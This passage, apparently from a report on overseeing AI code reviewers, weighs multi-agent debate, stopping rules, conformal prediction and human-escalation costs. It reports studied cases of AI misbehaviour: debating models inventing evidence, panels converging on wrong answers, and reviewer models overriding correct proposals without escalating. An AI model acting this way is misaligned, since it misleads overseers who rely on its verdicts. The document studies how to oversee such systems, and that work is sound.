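Disagreement resolution makes fewer errors, but the reviewers agree on the wrong answer in 200 cases, so even a perfect judge of the remaining disputes could raise accuracy only to 80%. The advantage also depends on the judge being weak. The reviewers settle 700 cases themselves and get 500 of them right, or 71%. A judge who could decide those 700 cases with more than 71% accuracy would do better if the reviewers had kept their sides.

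The hidden share was probably larger in the real experiment. Nearly all discussions ended in consensus, and the final answer was wrong 37.9% of the time. But these percentages apply only to questions on which the models initially disagreed. If reviewers initially disagree on a quarter of all code changes, hidden errors in 20% of those disputes would affect 5% of all changes. Mistakes that the reviewers share from the start would add to that 5%.

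### Cooperation with the judge still in charge

Reviewers can also cooperate without having to agree. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests pairs of models on deciding whether GPT-4's responses to various tasks contain mistakes. It compares competitive debate, in which each model tries to win, with debate aimed at consensus and with a collaborative version. In the collaborative version, each model still defends an answer but is told to supply evidence the other has missed, accept valid points and say how its own claim could be wrong. A program checks the models' quotations against the source, and a judge reads the whole exchange. If the models' first answers agree, they skip the debate.

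The scores below are averages over ten runs. They combine the share of mistakes found with the share of alarms that were correct, with more weight on finding mistakes. The judge ran on the same model as the first debater in each pair.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
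| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1-70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debaters often invented evidence or overstated their case, while those seeking consensus tended to repeat each other. Competitive debate also did worse because the models had to argue even when their first answers agreed. Skipping those debates improved its scores, but they were still lower than those of collaborative debate. Collaborative debate scored only slightly higher than consensus-seeking debate. GPT-4o-mini did better alone than with the weaker Mistral model.

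Chen and colleagues support the ranking with a proof, but it compares the worst stable outcome of competitive debate, in which the judge learns nothing from the arguments, with the best stable outcome of collaborative debate. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the proof is.

The choice of judge mattered much less when the debaters cooperated. Switching the judge between GPT-4o-mini and Llama changed the competitive score by 8.9 points and the collaborative score by 0.4. An overseer with a mediocre judge could therefore ask the reviewers of the payment code to quote the relevant lines and concede valid points while still defending separate verdicts. This would give the judge better evidence and keep the dispute visible.

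## When to stop a debate and call in a human

Each additional round of debate costs money, as does a human check. Since reviewers and judges can both be wrong, the overseer has to decide when to end the debate, and then whether to accept the panel's answer or have a person check it.

### What a missed error costs

If the overseer accepts an answer, the expected loss is the chance that the answer is wrong times the cost of a missed error. If a human checks it, the overseer pays for the check. Assuming the human always finds the error, the overseer should call one when

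chance of error × cost of a missed error > cost of a check

Dividing both sides by the cost of a missed error gives a threshold:

chance of error > cost of a check ÷ cost of a missed error

Suppose a check costs 40 and a missed error costs 500. The threshold is then 40 ÷ 500, or 8%.

In the invented example of 1,000 reviews, the chance of error before the debate was 7.7% for unanimous votes and 18.2% for split ones, so only the split cases need human review. After the conformist debate, the chance of error was 9.8% for unanimous votes and 25% for split ones, so every case needs human review.

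| Policy | Human checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every answer | 0 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Check every answer | 1,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Check cases that split in the first round | 220 | 60 | 38,800 |
| Check cases still split after the debate | 12 | 97 | 48,980 |

Waiting for the debate to end and checking only the remaining splits costs nearly as much as checking nothing. Checking only the first-round splits costs the least, but it saves just 1,200 compared with checking everything, because 7.7% is close to the threshold. If a missed error cost 1,000, the threshold would be 4%, and the overseer should check every case with or without a debate.

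Human reviewers also miss errors. If they find only 80% of them, a check prevents an average loss of 400 when the answer is wrong, so the threshold rises to 40 ÷ 400, or 10%. Unanimous answers after the debate, which are wrong 9.8% of the time, would then no longer be worth checking.

To use this rule, the overseer needs the chance of error at the moment the debate stops. Most stopping rules measure something else.

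### What stopping rules treat as evidence

| The debate stops when | What the rule treats as evidence | What the overseer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| It reaches a cap on rounds | Nothing | A budget |
| All reviewers agree | Agreement | Nothing |
| The distribution of votes stops changing | Stability | Questions with known answers |
| A running test favours "converged" or "not converged" | Scores from a judge of how closely the reviewers agree | Past debates of both kinds |
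| Only one answer remains plausible | The reviewers' stated probabilities | Past cases with known answers |

A cap keeps a debate from running indefinitely, but reaching it doesn't make the latest answer any more likely to be right. The Contrast Security run hit its cap with a known bypass still in the code. An overseer should therefore record a debate that reaches its cap as unfinished, not approved.

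*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the unanimity rule. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answered ten-option exam questions in eight fields, then debated for up to three rounds. In every field, more than 70% of debates stopped by the end of the first round. Of the answers that were unanimous before the last round, 5.1% were wrong in mathematics and 32.1% in law. An overseer willing to tolerate an error rate of up to 8% could have accepted unanimous answers only in mathematics.

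Hu and colleagues stop a debate when the votes have settled. Panels of seven copies of a model answer a set of questions, and after each round the researchers count how many copies answered each question correctly. They fit a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions to these counts. A Beta-Binomial distribution describes the number of successes in seven tries when the chance of success varies from question to question. A mixture of two can describe a set in which some panels mostly succeed and others mostly fail.

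For each round, the fitted model gives a curve showing the share of questions on which the panel's accuracy is at or below each level. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the curves for two successive rounds. For example, if the panel is at or below 50% accuracy on 40% of questions after one round and 43% after the next, and the curves are closer everywhere else, the statistic is 0.03. The debate stops once the statistic has stayed below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. The rule requires two rounds because on one benchmark the statistic fell below the limit by round three, rose again, and didn't settle until round six.

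This rule ended debates after two to eight rounds instead of ten and lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point. But stable votes can be wrong. On one benchmark, most panels soon had either seven right answers or none, and the votes were equally stable in both cases. The method also requires knowing the right answers and makes one stopping decision for the whole set of questions, so an overseer could use it to choose a cap for future reviews, but not to decide when to end a particular debate.

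### A test that can report "no consensus"

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, adapts a sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each round, a judge model scores how closely the reviewers' positions agree, from 0 to 1. The test compares how probable that score is in debates that have converged and in debates that haven't, and multiplies the ratios from successive rounds:

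running ratio = (probability of score 1 if converged ÷ probability if not) × (the same for score 2) × …

If the overseer accepts a 5% chance of each kind of mistake, the test reports consensus when the ratio reaches 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19, and no consensus when it falls to 1/19. In Morandi's worked example, a first score of 0.85 is about 111 times as probable if the reviewers have converged as if they haven't, so the debate stops with consensus. A first score of 0.20 is about 51 times as probable if they haven't converged, so the debate stops without consensus. A score of 0.60 is only 2.45 times as probable if they have converged, so it would take four in a row to pass 19.

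The no-consensus report distinguishes a panel that shows signs of real division from one that ran out of rounds. Morandi recommends sending such cases to a stronger model or a human. In simulations, 23% to 38% of debates ended this way, but those rates mostly depend on how many debates Morandi assumed would never converge.

Morandi had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro debate school mathematics problems and multiple-choice exam questions. The test was whether the models converged on the right answer, rather than just whether they converged.

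| Questions and method | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, vote without debate | 99.0% | 3 |
| Mathematics, five rounds | 99.0% | 15 |
| Mathematics, sequential test | 97.0% | 4.1 |
| Exams, vote without debate | 94.4% | 3 |
| Exams, five rounds | 93.8% | 15 |
| Exams, sequential test | 94.2% | 32 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. On the exam questions, 99.5% of debates ran to the cap of eight rounds because the judge's scores carried almost no information. The scores averaged about 0.95 in debates that ended with a wrong answer and 0.93 in those that ended with a right one, so the likelihood ratio for agreement was close to 1. Before using a test based on such scores, an overseer can compare the scores from past debates that ended with right and wrong answers, and drop the test if they look alike. This comparison needs more cases than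 Morandi's 40 per benchmark. At these accuracies, 40 exam questions would include only two or three wrong answers, and 40 mathematics problems would usually include at most one.

The stopping rule in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025) also depends on the quality of the evidence. Two models debate until their uncertainty and disagreement have both stopped falling and the passages they cite are relevant enough to the question. On 1,500 diagnosis cases with GPT-4o-generation models, removing the evidence filter lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. That result supports filtering what reviewers may cite more than it supports the stopping rule, and a relevant passage can still lead to the wrong diagnosis.

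### Keeping every plausible answer

Wang and colleagues propose conformal prediction as an alternative to stopping when all the reviewers agree. This statistical method turns the reviewers' probabilities into a list of answers with a known chance of containing the right one. Suppose an overseer has 99 past code changes whose faults are now known.

1. The panel debates each past change for a fixed number of rounds. Each reviewer then gives a probability for every possible finding, and the overseer averages them.
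2. For each change, the overseer subtracts the average probability of the right finding from 1. The resulting score is high when the panel thought the truth unlikely.
3. The overseer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest. For a 95% guarantee, the cut-off is the score in position 0.95 × (99 + 1), or 95th. Suppose it is 0.90.
4. For a new change, the overseer keeps every finding whose score is at most 0.90, which means an average probability of at least 10%.
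5. If one finding remains, the overseer acts on it. If several remain, a human chooses between them. If none remains, a human reviews the change from scratch.

Three reviewers might give these probabilities for the payment code.

| Finding | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | Average | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code is sound | 92% | 90% | 64% | 82% | Yes |
| It charges customers twice | 5% | 7% | 30% | 14% | Yes |
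| It rounds amounts wrongly | 3% | 3% | 6% | 4% | No |

All three reviewers would vote "sound", so a debate that stops at unanimity would approve the code. But the conformal list still includes the double charge, so the case goes to a human who knows what to look for.

The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If the new change resembles the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions among them. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the cut-off, in which case the right finding is on the list. This holds even if the reviewers' probabilities are inaccurate, but poor probabilities make the lists longer.

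The argument assumes that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If the shop starts writing a different kind of software or replaces one of the models, the overseer has to collect scores again. The guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance, so it doesn't cover an overseer who stops as soon as one answer remains.

Even if the panel's lists include the correct answer 95% of the time, the lists with only one answer may be right less often. If the panel reviews 1,000 changes and leaves the correct answer off 50 lists, it has met the 95% target. But if only 200 lists contain a single answer and all 50 failures are among them, an overseer who acts on those answers is wrong a quarter of the time.

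### What the lists caught

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 4,158 questions. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 of them, and 469 of these debates (23.9%) ended with the models agreeing on a wrong answer. The number of wrong agreements rose with each exchange, from 278 after the first to 414 after the second. Another 117 panels were unanimous from the start and also ended in agreement on a wrong answer, bringing the total to 586.

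After the last exchange, the 95% lists contained more than one answer in 480 of the 586 cases (81.9%), so the method sent those cases to a human. Only 117 of the 586 panels had agreed from the start, so at least 363 of the cases it sent came from the 469 panels that began in dispute. The method also sent 31.9% of the 3,434 correct consensuses to a human.

Of the unanimous answers, 14.6% were wrong, which is above the 8% threshold, so without further information a human should check all of them. Among those with several answers on the list, 30% were wrong, compared with 4.3% of the rest. If each check costs 40 and each missed error costs 500, checking only the first group would cost about 116,000, including missed errors, while checking every unanimous answer would cost about 161,000.

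The results varied by field. In law, the method sent 97.5% of wrong consensuses to a human but also 95.9% of correct ones, so it was almost the same as checking everything. In mathematics, it caught only 4 of 35 wrong consensuses, but so few unanimous answers were wrong that accepting them all would have been reasonable at these costs.

Simpler rules did almost as well. The last row of this table follows from the study's counts.

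| A unanimous answer goes to a human if | Wrong answers caught | Right answers sent needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| The conformal list contains several answers | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| The top answer's average probability is below 95% | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| The first-round vote was split | 80.0% | 39–44% |

An overseer who had saved the first-round votes would have caught nearly as many errors without asking for any probabilities, though with more unnecessary checks. Only the conformal method provides a guarantee and a list of alternatives. The list doesn't help the human when the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", because listing both adds no information.

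Debate can also make a strict guarantee useless. When a panel confidently agrees on a wrong answer, it gives the right one a probability near zero. A 99% guarantee has to cover nearly all such cases, so the cut-off becomes so loose that almost any answer makes the list. In chemistry, the average list under a 99% guarantee grew from 7.1 of the ten options before the debate to 8.3 afterwards.

### When to reverse a majority

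An overseer may want to overrule a panel without paying a human to step in each time. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,754 questions that three models from different companies had debated. The models ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of those.

The researchers trained a statistical classifier, not a language model, to decide when to side with the dissenter. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often reviewers changed sides, whether the dissenter kept offering new arguments and how many endorsements each side received. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by rating the arguments. The researchers compared the classifier with GPT-4o reading the whole debate and choosing a side.

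| Who decides | Wrong majorities reversed | Right majorities reversed | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

GPT-4o found more of the wrong majorities but spoiled even more right ones. The classifier succeeded by intervening rarely. It still needed training on debates with known answers, and the researchers chose its cut-off for each benchmark using the same questions they reported results on. They acknowledge that this may have inflated its results, especially on benchmarks with few split votes.

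The classifier also doesn't remove the need for a human. After its reversals, 145 of the 686 split cases (21%) would still have the wrong answer, far above the 8% threshold. It makes more sense for choosing the default answer when no human is available.

### Overruling only with evidence

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) limits what a reviewer may overrule instead of predicting when the reviewer will be right. A model chooses one of seven options under two rules. The option must respect a protected limit, such as a budget, and should be the best overall of those that do. A second call to the same model reviews the choice and recommends an option.

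Under free override, the reviewer's recommendation always takes effect. Under the "evidence gate", it takes effect only if the reviewer gives figures showing that the original choice breaks the limit and the replacement doesn't, and a program confirms them. Ali applied both rules to the same reviews, so any difference in outcome came from the reviewer's authority, not from what it wrote.

The gate protected every correct proposal, but it also stopped reviewers from improving a choice that respected the limit without being the best one. Each figure below is out of 96 cases.

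| Task and model | Correct proposals spoiled by free override | Improvements missed because of the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a policy, Qwen3-8B | 85 | 2 |
| Choosing a policy, Mistral Small | 85 | 6 |
| Choosing projects, Qwen3-8B | 57 | 49 |
| Choosing projects, Mistral Small | 39 | 84 |

The gate is designed so that it can't spoil a correct proposal. The experiment therefore measures how much damage the gate prevents and how many useful repairs it blocks. It blocked almost no repairs of proposals that broke the limit.

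If both kinds of loss cost the same, we can work out when the gate is better. Among proposals that respect the limit, the share that are already correct must exceed

improvements missed ÷ (improvements missed + correct proposals spoiled)

For Mistral, this is 84 ÷ (84 + 39), or 68%, on the project tasks and only 7% on the policy tasks. If a panel is right 90% of the time, as in the invented example, the gate would do better at all four of these rates.

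Ali also let the reviewer keep, replace or escalate the proposal. In 288 reviews, neither model escalated. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the limit, while Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. These are small models given all the facts in artificial tasks, so they may have had little reason to escalate. But Mistral's results show that a reviewer can replace every correct proposal with a worse one and still never escalate, so the overseer should make that decision.

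For the payment code, a gate might let a reviewer block the change only by supplying a test in which the customer pays twice. A complaint that the code is hard to read could not block it, even if justified, and would have to go to a person.

### Disagreements that cite code

Qiu and Gill add a similar demand for evidence to the debate itself. Their critic could originally only agree or disagree with the reviewer. After seeing critics withdraw valid concerns, they split disagreement into two types. In the first, the critic cites code that contradicts one of the reviewer's findings, and the reviewer must revise that finding. In the second, the critic raises a concern without such code, and the reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes the bug, so a confident general reply is no longer enough to end the dispute.

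They tested this on 100 real code changes by comparing the AI's comments with those of human reviewers. The original debate had an F1 score of 0.457, lower than a single AI reviewer's 0.495. Requiring citations raised the score to 0.533, above the 0.503 of two AI reviewers who never communicated. The original debate also produced too many comments, because the critic endorsed the reviewer's hedged suspicions and added its own.

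The gain is promising but uncertain. Qiu and Gill used only one model, and they measured the improvement on the same benchmark whose failures they had studied to revise the instructions. The score also counts a real bug as a false alarm if the human reviewers missed it. Unlike Ali's gate, the method has no program to check the evidence, so a reviewer could cite a line that doesn't support its claim. It may also be harder to cite evidence when the bug is an omission, such as a time limit nobody wrote.

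### What to do before the reviewers talk

Shu found that a test result no longer changed any majority once the models had talked. As a precaution, the overseer can save the first-round verdicts and run outside checks before the models talk.

Saving the reviewers' initial verdicts takes almost no effort and helps identify the cases a human should check. In Wang and colleagues' study, the panel reached a wrong consensus on 5.3% of the 2,195 questions on which it was unanimous at the start, compared with 23.9% of those on which it was split. If the threshold for human review is an 8% chance of a wrong consensus, a human should check any case that began with a split, even if the reviewers later agree.

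The debate is still useful because, in the same study, the exchanges raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 67.6% to 80.0% in engineering and from 60.8% to 66.7% in law. The overseer can use the majority answer from after the debate, along with the warning from before it.

The case for running checks first is more mixed. Shu's result depended on counting the test as one of seven votes, and an overseer doesn't have to count it that way. A test that shows the code charging a customer twice proves the fault, however the panel voted and whenever the test is run. A passing test proves much less, because the code may still fail on inputs the test didn't cover.

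Even an incomplete test can replace many human checks. Suppose a test exposes 70% of the panel's errors, whether or not the vote was split, and never raises a false alarm. If a change passes, the chance of error falls from 18.2% to 6.3% after a first-round split and from 7.7% to 2.4% after a unanimous vote. Both are below the 8% threshold for calling in a human. In 1,000 reviews, the test would miss 30 errors, which would cost 15,000, compared with 38,800 for the best policy without the test. The test would therefore be worth running at up to about 24 per review. It would be worth less if it tended to miss the same bugs as the reviewers, which might happen if one of them wrote it.

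Timing matters most when a test takes too many resources to run on every change. The overseer then needs the first-round splits to choose which changes to test, and few splits may be left after a debate. A failing test also gives the reviewers a fact to discuss. However, they shouldn't see test results before their first vote, because a pass could lead all of them to approve the same faulty code. Shu withheld the test results from the judges in the first round.

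A sensible order is independent votes, then tests, then a debate if the remaining risk is too high and the reviewers have evidence to share. Some disputes have no usable test, such as whether customers will understand the message they see when a payment fails. If reviewers disagree on such a question and have no more evidence to share, it should go straight to a human, because a debate would probably lead them to agree without answering the question.
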